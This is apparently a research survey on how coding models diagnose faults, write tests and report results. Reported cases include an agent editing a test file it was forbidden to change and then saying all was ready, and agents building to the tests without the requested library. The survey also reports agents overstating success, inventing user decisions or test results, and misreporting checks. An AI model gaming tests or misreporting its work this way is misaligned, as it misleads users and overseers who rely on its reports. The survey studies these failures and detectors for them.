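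Even that advantage may not come from the trace. After a failed test, the model was told to fix the bug, which assumed there was one. When given the trace, it was asked whether the program was correct and told to repeat it unchanged if so. No condition combined a failed test with permission to leave the program unchanged. If the model had been free to reject its own test, it might have avoided much of the loss.

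### Judging the assertion with the code in view

Letting a model reject tests helps only if the model can tell a wrong test from a right one. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested this on code from 24 Java projects. They showed a model a method and a test and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. They had planted a fault in the method in half of the cases and replaced the assertion with a wrong one in half of the cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model also saw the documentation and the rest of the class.

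| Model | Both correct | Only the code wrong | Only the assertion wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 62.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 46.6 | 66.3 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2 | 39.0 | 81.1 | 96.1 |
| Codestral | 80.6 | 72.0 | 48.4 | 77.0 |

The two middle columns cover the cases that matter after a failed test, where either the code or the assertion is wrong, but not both. Averaged over these two columns, the models answered correctly 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3 tended to label the assertion wrong, while Codestral, a model specialised in code, tended to label it correct.

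Every model was less likely to accept a correct assertion when the code was faulty. DeepSeek V3 accepted 55.2% of correct assertions when the code was correct and 39.0% when it was faulty. Konstantinou and colleagues infer that the models judged the assertion partly by what the code did instead of what it was meant to do. This is a good reason to have a model write its tests before it sees the program, as Chen, Tao and colleagues did.

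These results are out of date, because the models had to answer in one word without reasoning first, and reasoning makes a very large difference when current models predict what a program does. The models also got much of their information about the code's purpose from names. On a set of tests written by human developers, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1% when the researchers replaced test and variable names with meaningless ones.

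### Mostly valid tests that miss most planted faults

Current agents write far more reliable tests, at least from a good description. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October, had six agents write complete sets of tests for 165 command-line programs, using a detailed specification but without seeing the program. The researchers ran the tests on the real program to see how many were valid, and then on an average of 74 altered copies, each with one planted fault. In a separate trial, the agents wrote the programs themselves from the same specifications. All figures in the table are percentages.

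| Agent's model | Valid tests | Planted faults caught | Reference tests that its own programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1 | 55.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 | 50.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 37.7 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1 | 28.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1 | 19.3 | 65.4 |

Even when 96.1% of tests are correct, a set of 600 would contain about 23 wrong ones. A correct program would fail those tests, and its author could damage it by trying to make them pass. But the larger weakness is now that the tests miss faults. In a code-search tool, for example, one command has to accept several files, and an altered copy ignored all but the first. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing the command with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with one and missed it.

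When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the real program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Uncertainty about the correct outputs therefore doesn't explain the faults it missed. Egashira and colleagues attribute the low scores to small test sets and missing combinations of inputs.

The benchmark is hard by design, because most of the planted faults make exactly one reference test fail. Agents may well catch a larger share of the faults they actually make. On the other hand, the specifications were much more detailed than ordinary documentation, and a vague task description makes self-written tests less correct and less thorough. On 30 programs, replacing the specifications with the developers' own documentation cut the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests that were valid from 86.7% to 75.4%, and the share of faults it caught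 from 25.5% to 4.0%.

Some tests pass whether or not the code works. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 tested a function that processes incoming mail. The model chose a case in which the program had already seen all the messages, and asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls and left two messages in the mailbox. All three assertions still passed when the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`. When a test like this passes, a model has no failure that would prompt it to diagnose its code.

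### Do agents gain from writing tests?

An agent working on a real project can usually run tests that people have already written. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (February 2026) asked whether new tests written by the agent add anything. They studied 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, using a simple agent that decides whether to write tests.

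How often a model wrote tests had little to do with how many problems it solved. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one for 83.6% and solved 74.4%, and Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These comparisons between models are weak evidence, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of the models.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
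|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | -3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | -49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | -32.9% |

None of the four differences in problems solved is statistically significant. The range of uncertainty for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out that its tests helped. Agents told not to write test files could still run the project's own tests or try out a line of code directly.

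The files that agents called tests often printed values more than they checked them. Those written by Claude Opus 4.5 contained about four times as many statements that print a value as assertions that check one. A printed value can't raise a false alarm, because it isn't compared with an expected value, but the agent has to notice any error itself. In this respect, these files are more like TraceCoder's logs than a benchmark's tests.

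Agents left to build on their own work get weak guidance from their tests. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten current agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop features in several stages without seeing the results of the hidden tests. An agent's new code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the last test it ran in that stage had passed, and 45.2% of the time when that test had failed. When the last test had passed but the agent's code from the previous stage was already faulty, only 24.5% of stages passed the hidden tests.

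In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. This was plausible, since nearly half of these stages were correct. But the agents could easily have checked by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, and they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

The opposite happened in 239 stages that didn't start from faulty code. The agent's checks covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Wang, Wu and colleagues closely examined 60 of these stages. In 46 of them, the written specifications stated or implied the first expectation that the code failed to meet. The agents had the information but misread it or left out a case.

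### When the agent may change either side

When either the code or its tests could be wrong, an agent could reasonably revise both. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The model writes tests for a missing function before writing the function itself, and after each run it may change the code, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. The evaluation used 455 functions from eight Python projects and kept the projects' own tests hidden. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 90.8% of the tasks when it could revise its tests and about 80% when it had to keep its first ones. GPT-5 mini and a small Qwen3 coding model also did better when they could revise theirs.

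The risk of letting an agent change the tests is that it can always get a pass by editing the expected value. Yu and colleagues found that the agent spoiled correct code to suit a bad test, or dropped a good test to suit bad code, in fewer than 10% of the failed tasks. In most failed tasks, the final program passed the final tests but both were wrong or incomplete, so the agent had no contradiction left to examine. This is the case in the last row of the earlier table of disagreements.

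Running the right existing tests reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. According to *Done, But Still Working* (2026), agents based on Qwen3.6 27B often ran the existing tests in the file or module that held the hidden tests. When those existing tests passed, 28% of the patches still failed the hidden tests.

As another precaution, the repair instructions in *ExecCritic* (2026) tell the agent that a generated test may be incomplete, too specific or wrong, and that a failure doesn't prove the code is wrong. The agent is allowed to submit a program that still fails a test, an option that Chen, Tao and colleagues' models didn't have.

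Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave agents a small project in which a test and the code disagreed, and they had to find out which was wrong. The project also offered a shortcut that would make the job look finished, and a check hidden from the agent tested whether it did the right thing. Parikh ran 14 combinations of model and software three times per scenario. Most combinations never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut in any of their 12 runs on scenarios of this general kind. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

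This evidence is encouraging but thin. The 12 runs also include scenarios in which the job was only partly done, and Parikh doesn't give separate figures for cases where the test and code disagree. Even with those figures, three runs couldn't show much, because an agent that blamed the wrong side 30% of the time would still make no mistakes in three runs about a third of the time.

After recognizing that a test is wrong, a model must also decide what to do about it. In a scenario from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a committee's test expects to find 9 "beautiful numbers" between 13 and 15, but the right count is 0. The agents may not edit the test. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro both knew that the test was wrong, which was easy to see because the range holds only three numbers. GPT-6 Astra removed a line of code that returned 9 for this one input,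 left the test failing, and asked its team to have the committee correct it. It refused to restore the line when a colleague pressed it to. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the 9 to a 0 in the committee's file and told the team that everything was ready.

### Every test passes and the library is missing

Tests can be correct and still not check what someone asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library in another programming framework. The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour. These needed a page to click and drag on, so they ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

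In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not how the tests worked. One of these agents never ran the tests and scored 161. The other eleven scored 221 or 222.

Ma and colleagues then examined four parts of each library, such as sorting and row selection. In seven of the eleven runs with near-perfect scores, the demonstration page implemented at least one of these parts itself, and the library's version was either missing or unused. One run with GPT-5.5 passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library.

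To confirm this, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one run with GPT-5.5, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. In a run with Claude Opus 4.7, where the page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. Two agents, one task and three runs per condition are too few to show how common the problem is. But disabling the code is an easy way to check a pass, because any tests that still pass weren't testing that code.

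## Whether contradictions expose a wrong diagnosis

Someone can check a model's explanation of a fault by asking the model more questions about the fault and looking for conflicting answers. Tests and traces don't show whether the explanation is right, because tests show only whether the program gives the expected results, and a trace shows only what the program did.

If one of a model's replies identifies line 4 of `sum_even` as faulty and another identifies it as correct, one of them must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, because both replies could identify line 2 as faulty when it is correct. How useful it is to check for contradictions depends on how often they accompany wrong diagnoses and how often they accompany right ones.

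### How MetaReJ questions a model

*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* introduced MetaReJ in October 2026. It adapts *metamorphic testing*, a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as expected. For example, reversing a list should not change its sum. In MetaReJ, the input is a faulty program and the output is a model's account of how to fix it.

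1. Ordinary software rewrites the faulty program in many ways. Some rewrites keep its behaviour, and so its fault, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Others change its behaviour, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. MetaReJ runs the tests and keeps a same-fault variant only if it fails the same tests as the original, and a changed variant only if it fails different ones. It then picks five varied examples of each kind.
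2. The model sees the original program, the patch it wrote for that program, and one variant. It explains how to fix the variant.
3. In another prompt, the model sees the original program and the new explanation. It answers whether the explanation applies to the original: yes, no or not sure.
4. Explanations of same-fault variants should apply to the original, and explanations of changed variants should not. Each answer that breaks this rule counts as one violation, and each "not sure" as half.

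With $N$ variants of each kind, the violation score is

$$V = \frac{v_{\text{same}} + v_{\text{changed}}}{2N}$$

where $v_{\text{same}}$ and $v_{\text{changed}}$ are the violations for each kind of variant. MetaReJ flags the original explanation as wrong if the score is above 0.5.

MetaReJ can count a violation even when the model answers correctly. If line 4 of `sum_even` became `if n % 2 <= 1`, the program would add every number. This variant would fail a test with the list `[1, 3, 4]`, which the original passes, so MetaReJ would keep it. But the fix for both programs is to compare the remainder with 0. A model would therefore be right to say that this explanation also applied to the original, yet MetaReJ would count that answer as a violation. Such cases are probably uncommon, because right explanations had an average score of 0.10, compared with 0.73 for wrong ones.

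Both prompts show the model its patch rather than the explanation that MetaReJ is used to evaluate, so two different explanations of the same patch would get the same score. The researchers argue that a model that can explain a fault correctly should also be able to do the easier task of judging whether an explanation fits. On that reasoning, violations are a sign that the model doesn't understand the fault, regardless of its first explanation.

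### The missing check in JacksonCore-8

The paper's main example is a real fault in a Java library. Its `getTextBuffer` method returns stored text. When the text is in a single segment, the method returns it without checking that the segment exists.

Two repair systems tried to fix this bug. ThinkRepair, running on CodeLlama 13B, attributed the bug to returning the current segment. Its patch passed every available test but was wrong. ReInFix, running on GPT-4o, correctly attributed the bug to the lack of a check for a missing segment, and its patch was correct.

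MetaReJ rewrote the method's conditions as nested `if` and `else` blocks, which left the fault unchanged. ThinkRepair's model gave much the same explanation for this variant as for the original, but then answered that the explanation did not apply to the original. In another variant, MetaReJ introduced a new fault by changing `_inputStart >= 0` to `_inputStart > 0`. The model explained the new fault and answered that this explanation applied to the original too. Both answers were violations, so ThinkRepair scored 1. ReInFix's model answered both questions as expected and scored 0. In this case, the contradictions revealed a mistake that the tests had missed.

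### What a flag is worth

To evaluate MetaReJ, the researchers had two annotators judge each of 1,756 explanations from ThinkRepair, ReInFix and a third system, MORepair, which also runs on CodeLlama 13B. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed or were unsure. They found 1,217 of the explanations (69.3%) wrong. Most of the faults came from existing software projects, so the results are about diagnosis in general, not about models diagnosing their own code.

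Across the three systems, MetaReJ had an average *precision* of 0.92 (92% of the explanations it flagged were wrong) and an average *recall* of 0.64 (it flagged 64% of the wrong explanations). The precision is less impressive than it looks, because so many explanations were wrong that flagging every explanation would give an average precision of 0.72.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* corrects for this. Write $TP$ for wrong explanations flagged, $FN$ for wrong ones missed, $FP$ for right ones flagged and $TN$ for right ones left alone. Then

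$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1, random flagging scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores -1. For ReInFix, the published rates imply that the detector flagged about 203 of 406 wrong explanations and about 27 of 305 correct ones, which gives a score of 0.43. The average over the three systems was 0.39, which counts as a weak correlation on the researchers' scale.

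The same rates show how much a reader should trust an explanation before and after the check. Each figure below is the percentage of explanations that were right.

| System | Before the check | If flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 13 | 4 | 28 |
| MORepair | 29 | 14 | 50 |
| ReInFix | 43 | 12 | 58 |

The 14% figure for flagged MORepair explanations implies a precision of 0.86, but the paper reports 0.91. MORepair's other published figures, including its correlation, are consistent with 0.86.

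A flag from MetaReJ is therefore a good reason to reject an explanation from these systems, but an explanation isn't reliable just because MetaReJ didn't flag it. Even for ReInFix, the best of the three, 42% of the unflagged explanations were wrong.

Asking the same question again worked much worse. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, caught between 9% and 38% of the wrong explanations. When Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, did the judging in step 3, the correlation fell for all three systems, to between 0.25 and 0.36. A stronger judge should not lower the correlation if that step only requires judging explanations well, so the useful signal may be the model's disagreement with itself.

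### Wrong and consistent

The most common reason MetaReJ missed a wrong explanation was that the model's other answers were consistent with it. One of the researchers' examples is Lang-12, a fault in which a Java method that generates random text doesn't check whether its list of permitted characters is empty. ThinkRepair's model instead attributed the fault to a condition that required two values to be 0, when supposedly only one needed to be. For a variant with the same fault, the model gave the same explanation and answered that it also applied to the original code. For a variant without the condition, the model gave a different explanation and answered that this one did not apply to the original. Both answers met MetaReJ's criteria for a model that understands the fault.

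This weakness may matter more for stronger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between repeated answers, but at least as many that recur every time. MetaReJ's results fit this pattern, since it caught 50% of the wrong explanations from GPT-4o and about 70% of those from CodeLlama. However, the repair systems around the two models also differed.

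Consistent reasoning can hide an error. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on arithmetic word problems. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82. Every equation it wrote was true, but nothing in the problem called for multiplying 16 by 3.

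Of the model's wrong solutions, 67.1% contained no false equation. Hegde built a detector that looked for signs of error within a solution, such as false equations, unused numbers and values with no apparent source. It flagged 12% of the solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, and 18.3% of the correct solutions. When a model carries out a wrong plan correctly, the solution contains no signs of error for such a detector to find. The same can happen with code, as when a model takes "even numbers" to mean numbers at even positions and explains its program accurately.

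Hegde then used a test much like MetaReJ's, changing one number in the problem, calculating the answer that the model's written steps would now give, and asking the model the new question. With eggs at $5, the written steps give $205, but the model answered $450. Such conflicts appeared for 140 of 180 wrong-plan solutions, so questioning the model revealed errors that reading its solution could not. But conflicts also appeared for 45.5% of correct solutions, because the model got most of the new questions wrong. When the two answers agreed, the original solution was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% overall.

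If a model applies the same wrong plan to the new question, its answers agree and the error goes undetected. Hegde warns that the test would reveal less about a model whose errors are more systematic.

### Tests as a measure of understanding

The studies so far judge a model's statements, but Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, judged the tests it writes, since a computer can check those. They evaluated GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, on 832 faults from Defects4J. Each model received the faulty functions and the failing tests, then wrote a patch, followed by more tests that should reveal the same fault.

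The researchers ran each new test on the faulty program, the developers' fixed version and the model's patched version. They counted a test as valid if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' version. The share of valid tests was 48.4% for GPT-5, 34.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.5% for Claude.

They examined a sample of 269 tests by hand and found a misunderstanding in 185.

| Problem with the test | Number |
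|---|---|
| It did not compile | 64 |
| It left out a condition needed to trigger the fault | 46 |
| It expected the wrong output or exception | 34 |
| It covered only part of the fault | 13 |
| It passed on the model's patch but failed on the developers' version | 9 |
| It failed for a reason unrelated to the fault | 8 |
| It never reached the faulty code | 7 |
| Its assertion was too weak | 3 |
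| Other | 1 |

In one case, the developers had fixed a Java method by making it treat two references to the same object as equal. Claude's test only compared objects with `null`, Java's marker for "no value". The faulty method already handled those comparisons correctly, so the test could not reveal the fault.

The 64 tests that did not compile are weak evidence of misunderstanding. Many referred to a name that did not exist, lacked an import or used the wrong version of the test framework. A model can make these mistakes even when it understands the fault. The annotators' initial agreement on these categories was also only moderate.

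The nine tests that were consistent with the model's patch but not with the developers' version matter most for this question. The model's patch and its test contained the same mistake about what the program should do, so comparing them would have revealed no contradiction.

### Good patches with bad tests

If a good patch depends on understanding the fault, the tests written alongside it should be valid. These tests were valid more often than those written alongside bad patches, but many were still invalid. Depending on the model, 32.3% to 54.3% of tests were valid when the patch passed the developers' tests, compared with 25.8% to 42.7% when it failed. These are percentages of tests, not faults, and a model could write several tests for one fault.

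Passing patches can also be wrong. The researchers examined 812 repairs by hand and found 590 flawed, including some that passed every test. Of the flawed repairs, 45.9% changed code that had not caused the failure. Some passing patches with invalid tests may therefore have contained the same error as their tests.

Cai and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation. Some faults are easier both to test and to fix, so success at testing could be correlated with success at fixing even if the model's understanding had no influence on the patch.

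Their results on a separate task are more directly relevant. The models received the same faulty functions and failing tests, but before writing a patch they had to predict which lines would run. The next table gives the percentage of faults for which the patch passed.

| Model | Patch, then tests | Predicted lines, then patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.3 | 48.4 |
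| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 55.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 scored about 10 points higher when they worked through the run first. This is some evidence that writing an analysis before a patch can improve the patch, but the prompts also differed in other ways, and each model answered each prompt only once.

### Changing the explanation

To find out whether explanations guide repairs, researchers have to change the explanation and keep the fault the same. Olausson and colleagues did this in 2023 when they replaced GPT-4's explanations with better ones by people. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, also tried wrong explanations. They gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, each with a right diagnosis, a wrong one or none. The wrong diagnosis confidently blamed a real but innocent part of the program and told the model what to change there. The percentages of programs repaired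 were:

| Model | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3 | 85.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 65.6 |
| GLM-5 | 86.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8 | 58.2 |

For the three open models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder, a wrong diagnosis was worse than none. One program called a method named `to_back`, but the method was defined with the misspelt name `to_backt`. The wrong diagnosis was that another method mishandled a right turn made while facing left. Qwen3-Coder rewrote the code for that turn, and the program still failed.

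Most models repaired more than half of the programs despite a wrong diagnosis, so they could ignore it or work around it. All the models ran with little or no reasoning, which may have made them more likely to follow the diagnosis. Because each diagnosis was also an instruction, the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the instruction.

When Jaiswal and colleagues asked the models separately whether the wrong diagnoses had found the root cause, the models usually answered no. The researchers conclude that the models knew the diagnosis was wrong and followed it anyway. If so, checking for this contradiction would be useful, because a system could ask the model to judge the diagnosis before starting a repair. But the researchers asked only about wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have done just as well.

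In *Poison Valleys*, Skarich (2026) separated the explanation of a fault from the plan for fixing it. One of the two tasks was to repair a queue that hands out several items at once and must hand out none if the database fails partway. Marking each item as available again is not as good as undoing the whole operation, because another program could see the items in between. The wrong explanation was that the two are equally good, and the wrong plan turned this idea into specific changes to the code. The other task was to find the shortest route on a map with restricted roads. Skarich tested five models from 2025 and 2026, three on each task.

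| What the model received | Failed repairs, queue | Failed repairs, routes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanation, right plan | 21.9% | 53.4% |
| Right explanation, wrong plan | 54.7% | 83.0% |

A wrong plan did much more harm than a wrong explanation, and the gap stayed at around 30 points when Skarich gave both conditions the same mix of models and errors. When the plan was wrong, adding the matching wrong explanation raised the failure rate by only 6.3 points for the queue and 2.2 for the routes. An explanation seems to affect the code mainly through the changes it leads the model to plan. The size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain, because Skarich tested only two, both designed to contain traps.

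Correct diagnoses can also help agents that work on whole projects. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gave several agents a diagnosis of the failure. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 78% of the patches by the agent AutoCodeRover solved the problem, compared with 61% without the diagnosis. With Qwen3.5, the figures were 68% and 45%. AutoCodeRover wrote slightly fewer patches when it had the diagnosis, but the total number that worked was higher.

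In all these experiments, the diagnosis came from outside the model that wrote the repair. The results show that a model can use a good diagnosis and be misled by a bad one. A model's own explanation may influence its repair less, especially if the model has already chosen the repair and writes the explanation to fit it.

### When a flag is worth acting on

A system that finds a contradiction still has to do something about it, such as asking the model to try again. Hegde worked out when this helps. Let $\pi$ be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, $R$ the share of those that a new attempt corrects, and $D$ the share of flagged right answers that a new attempt spoils. Trying again gains more answers than it loses if $\pi R$ is greater than $(1-\pi)D$, which means

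$$\pi > \frac{D}{R+D}$$

On the word problems, new attempts corrected 12.3% of the flagged wrong answers and made 74.6% of the flagged right answers wrong. New attempts could therefore raise accuracy only if more than about 86% of the flagged answers were wrong. The actual share was 87.6%, and the net gain was 8 correct answers out of 1,319 problems.

The same rule helps explain why self-written tests did so much harm in the experiments by Chen, Tao and colleagues. When one of GPT-4o's HumanEval programs failed tests the model had written, the program was wrong only 23% of the time. Repair could therefore help only if it fixed wrong programs at more than three times the rate it broke correct ones.

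MetaReJ's flags are much more precise. At its 88% precision on ReInFix, retrying flagged answers would break even if it fixed wrong answers at only a seventh of the rate at which it spoiled right ones. This calculation assumes that a wrong explanation means a wrong patch, but some wrong explanations come with patches that work. The MetaReJ experiments also didn't retry the flagged answers, so they don't show how often a new attempt would have led to a better repair.

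## Whether coding agents report their test results accurately

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report on what it changed and whether the tests passed. Many users read the report instead of the code, and an agent that resumes the work later may rely on it too. A good diagnosis doesn't help a user much if the report misstates the result.

Suppose an agent has changed line 4 of `sum_even` to compare the remainder with 0. Its report could mislead the user in several ways.

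- *The log contradicts a claim.* The agent writes that all tests pass, but its last test run ended in a failure.
- *The log doesn't support a claim.* The agent runs one test, with the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and writes that the function now works for every list of integers. This happens to be true, but one run can't establish it.
- *The agent misread the task.* It took "even numbers" to mean the numbers at even positions, wrote tests to match, and correctly reports that they pass.

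An *unfaithful claim* is a statement in a work report that the agent's own records contradict or do not support, even if the agent made it in good faith, for example after misreading a log. An agent can misunderstand the task and still report every test result correctly.

### What users caught agents getting wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. To find clear examples, the researchers looked for conversations in which a user disputed an agent's claim about the work and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unfounded. They compared each claim with the record of the agent's commands and their output, and sorted 339 claims by what was wrong with them.

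| Problem | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3 |
| Misreported observation | 13.3 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4 |
| Work or evidence credited to the wrong source, place or version | 8.3 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had several problems. Of all the claims, 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check, such as a test run, and 7.4% stated a cause without enough evidence.

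Every claim in the set is one that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so these shares are not rates for all reports. Users notice an overstated success as soon as they try the feature and it fails. They are less likely to notice a miscount or an invented cause, so overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of this set.

Correcting the problems took a median of three more messages from the user and almost six minutes of recorded agent activity, and one case in ten took more than half an hour.

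### Real results and conclusions that go too far

In one of these cases, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them, and said that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. When the user restarted the server, the same errors came back. The routine discarded any block of SQL that began with a comment, and every block did, so it never created a table. The agent had added the calls, but it had no evidence that they worked.

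In another case, a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode hung at startup. The agent rebuilt it and tested it with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The plugin initialised in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should now start normally. It hung again on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that an accurate report would have given the mock-client result and said that nobody had yet checked startup in OpenCode itself.

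Both agents described something that had happened but concluded too much from it, as did agents in many of the other cases. One of these passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was running in production and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version.

Agents misreported the outcome of a check less often, and some of these errors look like honest misreadings. One agent ran a linter, a program that looks for style problems and likely mistakes in code, but kept only the output lines that contained "Checked". The remaining line showed the number of files and that the linter had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A linter can find problems without fixing them, and a later run found a formatting error.

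The unsupported causes are the most relevant to self-diagnosis. When an audio program played no sound, a second agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The final report stated as fact that the component's output contained no audio. The agent later got sound by bypassing a whole chain of components, which didn't show that this one was at fault. A user whose program now works has no reason to question the explanation. GPT-4's explanations in Olausson and colleagues' experiment were similarly overconfident.

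### How often reports contain an unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one suitable report from each where they could, for a total of 435. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Of those 162, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

The researchers called a claim unfaithful only when they found evidence against it or a specific point on which it went beyond the records. The lack of a test was not enough by itself. They didn't count claims they couldn't settle from the records as unfaithful, so the true share of unfaithful claims in this sample may be higher. The sample covers developers who chose to publish their session logs, and private company projects may differ.

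Another group of researchers had a language model judge 8,600 sessions, from SWE-chat and from their own work, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of them. They defined overselling as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supported, when an accurate statement would have been easy to make. They counted it as severe if it also had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production, or was flagrant, such as inventing a test result. They had a second model challenge every severe verdict.

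Two examples show how the researchers separated severe cases from borderline ones. One agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool, received an empty reply to each, and then wrote a file of decisions that the user had never made. The researchers judged this severe. Another agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. The researchers considered this a borderline case of overselling because the agent had written the link itself and the new version had gone live.

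The two rates also use different units, since the 37.24% is per report and the 1.8% is per session. This can't explain why the second is so much lower, because a session can contain many reports, and under the same definition the rate per session should be higher. Most of the gap must come from the definitions. The 37.24% includes errors made in good faith and small errors, such as a wrong count in an otherwise usable comparison of directories, while the 1.8% excludes both. The figures are compatible if agents often overstate their results a little but seldom do so outrageously.

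### Checking a report against the log

An unfaithful claim conflicts with the records or goes beyond them, so another model can look for it by comparing the claim with the records. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to do this. It splits a report into claims, compares each one with the record of the preceding work, and looks for the kinds of problem found in the 339 challenged claims. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

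| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Unflagged claims that were unfaithful | 3.3% | 9.8% |

The published rates imply that about 20% of the claims were unfaithful. A reader who accepted only the claims FaithDetector didn't flag would be wrong 3.3% of the time. FaithDetector is far more reliable than MetaReJ's check of explanations, but its task is easier because it can compare a claim with a record of what happened.

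The unfaithful claims were also concentrated in a minority of reports. Reports contained about six claims on average. If each claim independently had a one-in-five chance of being unfaithful, about 73% of reports of that length would contain at least one, which is about twice the share the researchers found. One unfaithful claim in a report is therefore a good reason to check the rest.

In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the program had a button marked "Load more". FaithDetector detected this error, which the plain prompt missed. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a claim that installing some packages had created a certain file. Installation normally creates that file, but the agent hadn't checked that it was there.

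The detector's scores may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the same researchers defined the problems, labelled the claims and designed the detector, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show whether the list of known problems helped or whether having the model check the report claim by claim would have been enough.

### Agents that admit they failed

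Impossible tasks should reveal whether agents are inclined to hide failure. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, programs with two tests that contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass both. The model never hid a failure. In 23 of 36 runs, it reported that it had not finished. In the other 13, it reported that the task was done but disclosed the problem, for example by saying that it had edited a test.

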